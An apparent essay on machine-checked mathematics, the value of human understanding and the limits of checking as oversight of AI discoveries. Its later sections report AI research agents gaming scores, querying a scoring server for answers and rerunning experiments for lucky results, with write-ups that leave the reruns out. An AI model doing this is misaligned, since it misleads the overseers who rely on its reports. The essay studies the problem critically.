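If a theorem is reliable because a checker accepted it, the checker has to be reliable too, and so does whatever people used to test the checker. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) regard this as a fatal problem for machine-checked mathematics, because the checker's kernel depends on a compiler, which depends on an operating system.

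Faults at these levels occur. Yu and Jia mention a bug in Coq's kernel in the early 2010s and a 1994 Pentium processor that made arithmetic errors. Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler, the program that turns readable code into machine instructions, can secretly add a flaw to a program whose own code is clean. It can also add this behavior to new versions of itself, so reading their code would not reveal it.

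Small kernels and separate checkers reduce the risk. Suppose two checkers each miss one error in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same error once in a million cases. Now suppose they also share a fault, perhaps in copied code, that lets one error in 10,000 past both. Out of a million errors, about 100 will get through because of the shared fault and about 1 by chance, so the risk is about 1 in 9,900. A third checker with the same fault would barely reduce that risk, because it would miss the same 100 errors.

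### The kernel bug of July 2026

The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture tested this system. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the bug affected nested definitions, such as one that defines a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees. The kernel converts these to a simpler form before it checks them. The conversion dropped any part of the definition that played no role in building anything, so the kernel never checked that part. A meaningless expression there could lead the kernel to accept a contradiction.

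The part of Lean that people normally use to write definitions would have caught the expression, but a program can bypass it and send a definition straight to the kernel. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers published a fix an hour later.

The week-old version of nanoda checked the position that the kernel skipped, but it failed to verify the name of a type in another kind of expression. The false proof contained an expression of that kind in the skipped position. The two bugs were unrelated, so DeMillo and Lipton are wrong to blame blind spots that the two checkers shared.

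The calculation about independent checkers also assumes that errors turn up by chance, but someone looking for a false proof can combine a weakness in one checker with a different weakness in another. Ramana Kumar, who published the disproof, thought it a coincidence that nanoda's bug had been reported so recently, but he could not rule out that the AI model he used had seen the report. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

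In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubted that separate checkers were worth the trouble. He knew of no case in which one had caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted, and compared the large proof files they need to a spare car towed everywhere in case of a breakdown. Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used a specialised AI to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the separate checker nanoda caught all of them. People found these bugs by looking for them, so Paulson may still be right about proofs submitted in good faith. But anyone trying to exploit one of the bugs would also have had to get past nanoda. The Lean Language Reference confirms that some of them were dangerous only to people who did not use an external checker.

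### Where the chain ends

By October, Lean came with four additional kernels. Under Joachim Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. A compiler fault could still affect con-leche. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into another programming language and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. The two languages' compilers are very unlikely to have the same fault.

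The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so the argument is partly circular. A bug in that kernel could have let a false proof through, but only if the proof happened to rely on it. Claude also helped to make the Riemann proof, so the proof and con-leche might share a weakness, which is a good reason not to rely on con-leche alone. Checkers that people wrote themselves also accepted the Riemann proof.

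An assumption about set theory remains. Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is free of contradictions if and only if standard set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are very large sets, is too. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove that the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers are also provable in both systems.

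A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would show that the hypothesis is true, provided the checkers worked and Lean's logic has no contradictions. If the hypothesis were false, a long enough calculation could find a zero off the critical line, and Lean could in principle check that calculation. Lean would then prove both the hypothesis and its negation. Nobody can prove that the logic is consistent without assuming something at least as strong, but mathematicians already make a similar, somewhat weaker assumption when they rely on standard set theory.

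### Proof as a social process

In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis questioned the idea of certifying a proof by machine. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. Mathematicians read the proof, criticise it, generalise it and use it in their own work, and the theorem becomes more credible as it holds up. They concluded that formally verifying computer programs would not inspire the same confidence, because nobody would want to read the proofs.

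In a November 2026 paper, DeMillo and Lipton apply this to OpenAI's 722 papers, which they call industrial pollution. AI makes arguments easy to produce, but the attention needed to read them remains scarce. In their view, an unreadable machine proof is worse than undigested. It "fails to function as a proof at all", because mathematicians learn from it only that a check succeeded.

Informal argument is needed to get definitions right. In 1750 Leonhard Euler believed that V − E + F = 2 for every solid with flat faces, where V, E and F count its corners, edges and faces. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cubical hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians took about another century to work out which solids the formula covers. A proof checker's kernel can't check whether a definition matches what people meant, as the mismatched statements in OpenAI's release showed.

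Ordinary proofs also depend on readers more than textbooks suggest. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) knows of no mathematician who has submitted an article with proofs that strictly followed David Hilbert's formal definition.

But DeMillo and Lipton also predict that, for truly interesting theorems, formal provers will "always report *FAILED*" because the definitions will never be settled. In their paper, they still treat the Riemann hypothesis as open. Its certification refutes their prediction, because the kernels accepted the proof of a statement that experts had already vetted.

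The certification was a social process involving dozens of people, several of whom had spent the summer attacking and repairing the checkers. They criticised the statement and the tools instead of reading the proof. This protected against error better than the months experts spent reading Masullo's manuscript. Belief in a theorem may always depend on a community, but not all of its members have to read the proof.

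DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI companies to present a single result at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society. The speaker would have to explain the argument, defend its definitions and answer questions from the audience. On 21 November nobody, not even Alpöge, could have done this for the whole Riemann proof, yet people already had very good reason to believe the theorem. A failed talk would have shown how little mathematicians understood the proof, but would not have been a reason to doubt the theorem.

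## What human understanding is worth once truth is settled

The Fields medalist William Thurston argued in 1994 that mathematicians do not have a quota of theorems to fill. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) quotes him as saying that mathematicians succeed if their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math".

Thurston had learned this partly from his own career. In the 1970s he quickly proved important theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Other mathematicians began to leave the subject and advised students to avoid it, because they thought he was finishing it off. Thurston believed plenty was left to do, but few people could pick up his way of thinking from his terse papers. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining his ideas, and many others joined in. His theorems about foliations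 were correct, so better checking would not have kept people in the field.

### The Jacobian counterexample

On 20 July 2026, four months before he released the Riemann proof, Levent Alpöge announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* takes its title from his post. Akhil Mathew had suggested the question to him, and Alpöge credited the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the answer.

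The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, concerns polynomial maps, which take a point (x, y, z) to another point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. A map's *Jacobian determinant*, calculated from its derivatives, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a small region around each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. Keller asked whether a map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere must send *all* points to different places, so that another polynomial map can undo it. In one dimension the answer is yes, because a polynomial with a constant, non-zero derivative has the form ax + b.

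Alpöge's map takes (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, as anyone who knows some calculus can confirm. But it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, for example, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, so the first coordinate of the image is −13/16 + 9/16, or −1/4.

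A day after the announcement, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed all this in the proof assistant Isabelle. It also gave counterexamples in every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The two-dimensional case was still open.

Like Cole's factors, the map is easy to check and hard to find. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports on a blog post in which the mathematician Timothy Gowers notes that a proof has to cover every case, while someone looking for a counterexample can keep guessing until one guess works. But blind guessing would have been hopeless here, because three polynomials of degree seven have up to 360 coefficients between them, and their determinant can have 1,330, all of which must be zero except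 the constant term.

### What Tao's explanation added

Terence Tao explained the example in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, posted on his blog, What's new, on 21 July 2026. Others had already described the geometry behind it, and he wanted an account with as few unexplained "miracles" as possible.

He starts by multiplying a linear expression L = as + bt by a quadratic one, Q = cs² + dst + et². The product is a cubic. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, and any of them can serve as L while the other two make up Q. Three different pairs therefore have the same product. In Alpöge's example the cubic is s²t − ¼t³, which equals t(s − ½t)(s + ½t), and each of the three points corresponds to one way of splitting it:

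| Point | L | Q |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | t | s² − ¼t² |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | s − ½t | st + ½t² |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −s − ½t | −st + ½t² |

You can also double L and halve Q without changing the product, but this doubles their *resultant*, a²e − abd + b²c. Tao rules this out by requiring the resultant to equal 1. The requirement also prevents L and Q from having a common factor, because their resultant would then be zero. So if you change the pair slightly, you can still tell which factor of the product came from L. Nearby pairs therefore have different products, although pairs further apart can have the same one.

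The terms in the determinant cancel because the map sends nearby points to different places. Such a map has a determinant that is never zero, and over the complex numbers a polynomial that is never zero must be constant.

One step still lacks a full explanation. The pairs have five coefficients, and the condition on the resultant leaves four dimensions. Tao reduces these to three by also requiring the coefficient of s²t in the product to be 1. The counterexample works only because a polynomial change of coordinates turns the resulting set of pairs into ordinary three-dimensional space. Of the essentially three kinds of condition he could have added, only this kind has that effect. He proves by calculation that it does, but says he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation".

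The explanation also shows why the most obvious two-dimensional version fails. That version would multiply two linear expressions, but doubling one and halving the other leaves their resultant unchanged, so fixing the resultant no longer removes the unwanted freedom to rescale them. This rules out one approach in two dimensions, though it does not settle the conjecture there. Checking that the determinant is −2 could not have shown that this approach fails.

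### From the first proof to the right one

In August Tao described the stages that a solution should go through before mathematicians have got what they wanted from it:

1. Someone generates a proof.
2. People or computers verify it.
3. Someone writes it up so that others can follow it.
4. Other mathematicians digest it, accept it and use it in their own work.
5. It becomes part of the standard theory, with what Tao calls "its right proof rather than its first proof".

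He expects AI to speed up the early stages most, so that unread proofs accumulate before the later stages. He thinks the last stage is the slowest, the most valuable and the hardest for AI to speed up. He also warned that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. The Riemann proof fitted that description three months later.

The Jacobian counterexample reached the third stage in a day, and dozens of papers building on it appeared within a week. The Riemann proof passed the second stage in a day, but people were still working on the third in December. AI has helped with the later stages more than Tao's account might suggest, since Claude helped shorten the Riemann code enormously in under a week. But nobody has shown that the short version is the right proof in Tao's sense.

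AI can also make a proof too smooth. When people write proofs, they tend to slow down at the parts they found difficult, perhaps with an unusually careful lemma or an apology, and this helps readers see where to concentrate. Tao worries that AI will remove these signs. The "odorless" proofs that Klowden and Tao had described in March have a similar defect. Experienced mathematicians often judge an argument by its "smell" before they check the details, and a good smell comes partly from a clear account of which steps are hard and which are routine. Readers who know the strategy can often repair a small mistake, as Haken could with the four-colour proof, but an odorless proof gives them little guidance for doing so.

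### Would a machine's understanding do as well?

Suppose an AI system understood the Riemann proof as well as Thurston understood three-dimensional spaces, but no person did. Whether this would be a loss depends on why people value understanding.

One reason to value human understanding of a proof is that it lets mathematicians apply the method to new problems. Srivastava (2026), in *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, imagines that a machine had produced a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have learned that the theorem was true, but they would still have had to discover the ideas about modularity that made the real proof important. This is a good argument against opaque proofs, but a machine that understood modularity could have applied it without human mathematicians. The company Axiom has already used AI systems to extend the Riemann proof's method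 to other number systems. If people only want more theorems, a machine's understanding may be as useful to them as their own.

Understanding also helps people notice that they have asked the wrong question. A machine could flag that a formal version of Fermat's last theorem allows zero, perhaps sooner than a person would notice. But only people can say what they meant to ask, and they have to understand the statement well enough to confirm the error. This takes much less understanding than following the proof.

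Understanding one result often suggests the next question. In 1999, the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that would give anyone the answer to a mathematical problem they typed in (Enayat 2026, *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*). Rav thought such a machine would end mathematics, because people invent new methods and connect theories while looking for proofs (Weatherall and Wolfson 2026, *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*).

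Rav's argument is weaker against AI systems that also produce proofs, because his machine gives only verdicts. The Riemann code contains new methods, which people are now extracting. Machines can also propose new questions, and may become better at it than people. But people still have to decide which answers they care about, and it is hard to care about a question without understanding it.

A machine can help teach a student but can't take the student's place. Srivastava writes that understanding has to be "rebuilt in each mind", however good the teacher is. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) doubts that reading and digesting AI's proofs will be enough, because mathematicians understand best what they have written up themselves. He compares people who pass on a machine's explanations to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once, copying each one's moves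 against the other, and can win a game this way without knowing anything about chess.

Weinreich uses Tao's post on the Jacobian conjecture as his example and calls it a report of AI-generated thoughts. But Tao disclosed only that he had discussed the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations. The comparison with the novice also fails for anyone who can answer a question that the chatbot has not answered. Still, Weinreich is right that a fluent explanation is not evidence that the person who posts it understands it.

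If understanding is good in itself, a machine can't understand a result for you, any more than a friend can get a joke for you. A machine's understanding might be valuable too, but that would not make up for people's lack of it.

### More than a store of known truths

Several philosophers have argued that understanding has a value of its own. Jonathan Kvanvig (2003) describes it as grasping how the parts of a subject fit together and explain one another. He thinks people can understand something without knowing it. In his example, someone reads a book about why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America and can answer every question on the subject correctly, but the book's answers are true only by luck. Kvanvig thinks such luck rules out knowledge but not understanding.

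Duncan Pritchard argues that a person can have knowledge without understanding. A parent tells a small child that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The child knows why the house burned down but has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so the child doesn't understand why it burned down. Pritchard regards understanding as an achievement and thinks such achievements are valuable for their own sake.

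According to Alison Hills, understanding why something is true involves being able to follow an explanation, give one in your own words and work out what would be true if the reasons were different. A reader who has memorised Tao's post can repeat that the resultant must be 1, but one who understands it can work out what goes wrong with two linear expressions.

Catherine Elgin argues that understanding doesn't have to consist of truths. Physicists understand gases partly by treating molecules as points that don't attract each other, though real molecules have size and do attract each other. Mathematicians similarly treat the primes as if they were scattered at random. The number of heads in n coin tosses usually differs from half of n by something like the square root of n, which makes the square root in the Riemann hypothesis seem natural. But the primes aren't random, so this comparison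 can't be a step in a formal proof and wouldn't appear in a list of every accepted theorem.

Other philosophers reply that understanding why something is so is simply knowing why. Paulina Sliwa defends this view, and Stephen Grimm argues that the kind of luck in Kvanvig's example destroys understanding as well as knowledge. They could say that Pritchard's child lacks only further knowledge of how faulty wiring gets hot and sets wood alight.

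This reply is convincing about the child but less so about Hills's abilities, because people can memorise any number of reasons and still be unable to use them. Its defenders can count the ability as knowledge too, but then the two sides disagree about little more than a label. Philosophers of mathematics are no closer to agreement. Boston Review lists several recent accounts of mathematical understanding and finds that they all differ. But on any of these views, someone who has learned only that Lean accepted the Riemann proof doesn't understand why the hypothesis is true.

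### How much depends on the word "proof"

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to be something people can grasp and share. They say proofs are special because they give people reasons that don't depend on anyone's word. Mathematicians often trust each other in practice, but each could in principle check the argument alone. On this view, a derivation nobody can follow gives nobody such a reason, so it doesn't do what mathematicians need a proof to do, even if every step is valid.

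*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* quotes Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who welcomes new mathematical truths whether or not people can understand them. He has a good case. Gary Miller showed in 1976 that a fast test for prime numbers never makes a mistake if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. Anyone who accepts Alpöge's proof of that hypothesis can now rely on the test without understanding any of the proof. Number theorists have proved many other results that assume the hypothesis.

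Much of this disagreement disappears if you avoid the word "proof". De Toffoli, Duede and Nguyen could all say that the Riemann hypothesis has a certificate, and that nobody has yet fully explained why it is true. Duede and Davey already accept that a checker can show people that a theorem is true. According to Weatherall and Wolfson, De Toffoli and John Burgess argued in 2022 that many disagreements about how ordinary proofs relate to formal ones are merely terminological.

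Weatherall and Wolfson argue that a formally correct proof may not be useful to mathematicians, while an incorrect one can be very useful. For example, Heawood used the main idea of Kempe's failed proof of the four-colour theorem to prove the five-colour theorem. In their view, producing correct proofs is not by itself a contribution to mathematics. Miller's test suggests that this is too strong, at least when other results depend on the theorem being proved.

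People also disagree about what mathematicians should reward and publish in practice. The Clay Mathematics Institute is waiting for more understanding before it decides on the prize. Tao regards a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. He would go further than the institute and publish a result only if its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. This rule is sensible for journals, which have too few referees and exist partly to help people learn. But it would have been a bad reason to keep the Riemann code private in November, because the people now explaining the proof needed the code to work from.

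## Whether oversight of AI discoveries can rest on checking alone

Someone who only needs the Riemann hypothesis to be true can rely on its certificate and ignore the proof. But AI systems also discover programs, circuits and training methods, and people put these to work in ways that a check may not cover. Oversight of such discoveries means being able to judge what the AI system has produced and to correct or refuse it. The argument that checks are enough for this goes as follows:

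1. To oversee a discovery, people need to be sure that it has certain properties, such as being true, safe or fast enough.
2. A sound checker can make them sure of this.
3. People can use a checker without understanding the discovery.
4. So people can oversee AI discoveries without understanding them.

The third premise is true, since dozens of people checked the Riemann proof before anyone could explain it. The second premise is true of some properties. Lean can confirm that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones, but no program can confirm that a drug is safe without extensive information about the people who will take it.

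The first premise is the hardest to assess because it assumes that people know which properties to ask for. Knowing that is harder than it looks, even for a very simple program.

### A sorting routine that passes its check

Suppose you ask an AI system for a routine that sorts a list of numbers, along with a formal proof that the routine meets its specification. You specify that each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before it. A routine that always returns 1, 2, 3 meets this specification, and so does one that always returns an empty list, because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

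The specification must also require that each number occur equally often in the input and the output. If it required only that every number in either list also occur in the other, the routine could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. With the stricter requirement, every input has exactly one correct output.

Even with a proof that a sorting routine gives the right result, you may not know how long it will take. Many proofs about programs establish only that the result is right *if* the program finishes, so a routine that runs forever would pass. A routine that does finish could still be very slow if it tries every arrangement of the numbers until it finds one in order. An ordinary method sorts twenty different numbers with fewer than a hundred comparisons, but trying all of their roughly 2.4 × 10^18 arrangements would take about 77 years at a billion a second.

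The routine could also have side effects, such as deleting a file or sending a copy of the list to another computer. And if a shop uses it to sort customer records by surname, two customers called Smith can come out in either order. That matters if the shop has already sorted the records by date and wants those with the same surname to stay in date order.

You can find these gaps without following the routine's proof. You would notice the problem with the Smiths if you knew what the shop does with its records, and the problem with running time if you had seen other programs fail. But reading and understanding the routine can also help you improve the specification. A programmer who comes across an instruction to open a network connection will think of forbidding it, even if the possibility had never occurred to her.

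You can avoid listing every side effect by running the routine in a *sandbox*, a closed environment where it can only return a list. This forbids everything you haven't allowed, including things you haven't thought of. But a program that manages a data centre or controls a drug pump has to affect the outside world to be useful, so it still needs a good specification.

### Google's scheduling rule

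AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. One of its discoveries helps to run Google's data centres, where a program called Borg assigns jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are free, it can't take another job and those processors go to waste. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing machines that makes this less common. If a job would take a fraction c of a machine's free processors and a fraction m of its free memory, the machine's score is

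−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg picks the machine with the highest score.

A job that needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory scores −3 on a machine with 4 free processors and 16 free gigabytes, because c and m are both 1/2. On a machine with 4 free processors and 64 free gigabytes, m is only 1/8 and the score is −4.875, so Borg chooses the first machine. This happens because the last two terms add up to 2 if c and m are equal and to more if they differ. The rule therefore penalises machines on which the job would use up one resource much faster than the other. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room.

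An engineer can work this out in a few minutes. She can also see that the formula fails if a job requests no memory, because c/m then divides by zero.

Google tested the rule in a simulator built from past records of its data centres, including recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, and measured its effect after putting it into use. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been running for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. Mistakes would not have been very dangerous, because the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. It can waste capacity but can't put a job on a machine that is too small.

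Even so, Google did not want to rely on measurements alone. It chose AlphaEvolve's rule over a neural network trained by trial and error, partly because the rule performed better and partly because engineers could read it. Google DeepMind says readable code is easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. An engineer can use the formula to get a good idea of what will happen if Google buys machines with a different balance of processors and memory, which she couldn't do from the 0.7 per cent figure.

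Readability matters less when the check covers more. AlphaEvolve also proposed removing some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips. The old circuit could serve as the specification because the new one only had to do the same job with less space and power. The chip's designers confirmed that it did. While searching for a faster version of some code used in language models, the team compared each candidate's outputs with the original's on random inputs. Random tests can miss a rare failure, so experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

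In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describes a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of chips. Engineers can accept a circuit that surprises them if they can show that it computes the right function.

### Radio chips that engineers could not interpret

Emir Ali Karahan, Zheng Liu, Aggraj Gupta and colleagues, at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, let a program design antennas, filters and other parts for wireless chips. Engineers usually start with circuits they know and adjust them. According to Princeton University (2025), the Princeton group starts from what the chip has to do and works backwards to a design.

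*Researchers used deep learning and an evolutionary algorithm to design chips* describes a neural network that predicts how a given pattern of metal will transmit and radiate signals, and a search program that varies the patterns and tests which do best. Many of the resulting patterns look random. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the research, says in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* that people "cannot really understand them, but they can work better". The team manufactured a few of the designs and found that they worked.

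The mystery here is limited. Physicists know the equations for electric and magnetic fields, so engineers can simulate any pattern before they build it, but they don't have a simple account of what each part of the pattern does. If they need a filter for a slightly different frequency, they can't tell which piece of metal to change and have to run the search again, much as Cole would have had to search again to factor another number. This is a minor drawback if the search is quick.

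Measuring a finished chip gives good evidence that it works at the frequencies and temperatures tested. For a filter, that may be nearly all its users care about, and they can throw away one that fails. The designs so far have also been fairly simple. According to USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026), the Princeton work used a single layer of metal, while a modern chip can have up to two dozen. The newer designs at USC use several layers and come from a guided random search that needs no neural network or training examples. They are unlikely to be easier to interpret.

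### Proofs that an AI system is safe

In 2024 David Dalrymple and a large group of co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed extending formal checking to AI systems that act in the world. Their approach, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* must produce a proof, which others can check, that the system will stay within the specification if the world behaves as the model says. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm.

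For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin and food, and the specification might require blood sugar to stay above a safe minimum with a probability of at least 99.9999 per cent. If the model leaves out exercise, which also lowers blood sugar, a valid proof won't protect a patient who goes for a run. If the specification includes only the minimum, a pump that never delivers insulin may satisfy it, like the sorting routine that returns an empty list.

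In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts that adequate world models are available. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, accurate enough data about the starting conditions would be very hard to get. A speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, makes the same complaint about biology. He thinks one kind of proposal would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't yet know what much of human RNA does.

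Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied to Dickson that he agreed with most of the specific points but not the conclusions. He expected people to face much more powerful adversaries over the next decade, and AI systems to become much better at mathematics. The second prediction has come true faster than most people expected. But better mathematics helps mainly with the verifier. Even an AI system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would need measurements to work out how a patient's body will respond to insulin.

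By Gödel's completeness theorem, anything that is true in every situation a set of axioms allows can be proved from those axioms. So if a system is safe in every such situation, a proof of its safety exists. But the proof covers every situation that could really arise only if the axioms allow them all, and the theorem doesn't help anyone find such axioms. If the axioms are so loose that they also allow a patient's blood sugar to fall for no reason, no proof of safety will exist even for a good insulin pump.

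The proposal is more promising for systems that work with numbers or code. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add. His team used an automated method to extract the learned procedure as a short Python program, and proved in the verification language Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. The proof depends on an exact definition of addition, and there is no comparable definition of good medical advice. The method also produces a program that a person can read, in addition to the proof.

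### Rewarding work that people can follow

If people have to understand some results, developers could train AI systems to produce results that people can follow. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tried this with school mathematics problems. When they rewarded a language model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder for people to check. They then trained a smaller model to judge solutions, and rewarded the larger one for correct solutions that the smaller one scored highly. They also trained the larger model to write wrong solutions that looked right, so that the judge would learn to catch them.

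People with limited time became better at telling whether the helpful solutions were correct, although the training had used the small model rather than people. But the model trained this way gained only about half as much accuracy as the one rewarded purely for correct answers.

That might be acceptable for a result that someone has to understand before using it, but not for a proof that Lean can check anyway. It is also unclear how far the method extends. The training relied on problems with known answers, so the judge could learn which solutions were wrong. New discoveries have no known answers to train on, and a judge trained without them may come to prefer whatever is persuasive.

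MONA, a training method that Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, makes an AI system's plans easier to oversee by changing how the system is rewarded. Normally, if a long series of actions ends well, training reinforces all of them, even if nobody knows why some of them helped. Under MONA, an overseer judges how useful each step is likely to be, and later results don't affect the reward for that step. In one experiment, a model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training encourages the model to make the tests too easy so that its program passes. Under MONA, easy tests bring no later reward, so the model has no reason to write them unless the overseer is fooled into approving them.

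The drawback is that the system can't learn a good plan if the overseer doesn't see the point of its steps. An overseer who judged Go moves as the commentators in Seoul did might never have rewarded AlphaGo for anything like move 37. MONA therefore prevents some unexplained discoveries instead of helping people check them. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how valuable those discoveries would be and how much harm a bad plan could do.

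### When the check is a score

AI systems do a growing share of AI research, where there is often no theorem to prove. Researchers instead judge a new training method by its score on a set of test questions.

In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the agents' task was to train a strong model using only answers from a weaker and less accurate one. This is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the gap between the two models that a method closed:

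(accuracy with the method − weak model's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − weak model's accuracy)

Suppose the weak model gets 60 per cent of the questions right and the strong model could reach 80 with perfect training. A new method that takes the strong model to 75 scores 0.75. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel, reached 0.97 in five days and cost about $18,000.

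The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. For some mathematics questions, the most common answer was usually right, so one agent ignored the weak model and trained the strong one to choose that answer. Others used the scoring server to find correct answers, by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only if the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

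A proof assistant's kernel is much less vulnerable to repeated attempts than a scored test is. Each score reveals a little about the right answers, so an agent can use the scores to pass the test without doing what the test was meant to measure. Submitting a thousand bad proofs to a kernel does not make a false theorem any easier to prove, unless one of them reveals a bug.

The researchers disqualified these entries. The best legitimate method also worked on new kinds of task, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. But Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the method brought no statistically significant improvement on a much larger commercial model. Anthropic recommends that people inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers.

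So far, researchers can understand and verify the agents' methods. Wen and colleagues did so in far less time than they would have needed to think of the methods themselves. They could describe even the idea they call "alien", which is to keep the half of the training examples whose labels best fit patterns already present inside the strong model. They expect methods to become hard to verify if developers reward agents only for scores, and research would then no longer be about understanding. As a remedy, they suggest training the agents to be legible, as co-author Kirchner had done with school mathematics.

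### More tests and better records

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used stricter checks in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deceiving users or giving in to requests disguised to get round safety rules. A model that refused every request would score perfectly on tests for giving in to disguised requests, just as the empty list was in perfect order. The researchers therefore rejected any method that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also used several tests for each behaviour and kept one of them secret from the agents.

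Before each experiment, the agent had to write a short paper explaining its method and the reasons for it. A separate AI model compared the paper with the code and rejected it if they differed in any important way. The agent couldn't revise the paper after seeing its score, so it couldn't invent a reason for a lucky result.

The best methods reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour, did well on the secret tests and worked on larger models. Of 1,601 attempts, 39 involved cheating, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods the team reported came from these attempts.

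This is good evidence that better checks can make automated research more reliable. But the agents can work only on behaviour that someone has already learned to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no test because they are new or were too rare in weaker models to seem worth testing, and that these failures could become dangerous in stronger models. They also note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

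A more open-ended task gave worse results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one that the models had not seen. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised processors. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, adjusted for how much the model's technique slowed training. Claude Fable 5's technique achieved no real improvement.

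Both models still reported progress, after repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If chance alone typically moves scores by about one point from run to run, the best of twenty runs will be nearly two points above the average even if the technique does nothing. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns at all. Both write-ups explained their techniques in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

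A reader could have understood these write-ups perfectly and still been misled, so a clear explanation can't replace a check. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to carefully review all of such a model's research, which removes much of the benefit of automating it.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* relied on expert judgement instead of a score. Agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. Two cases is a small sample, but these graders knew the questions well enough to see what was missing, which no fixed test would have covered.

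### Evidence that an AI system can be trusted

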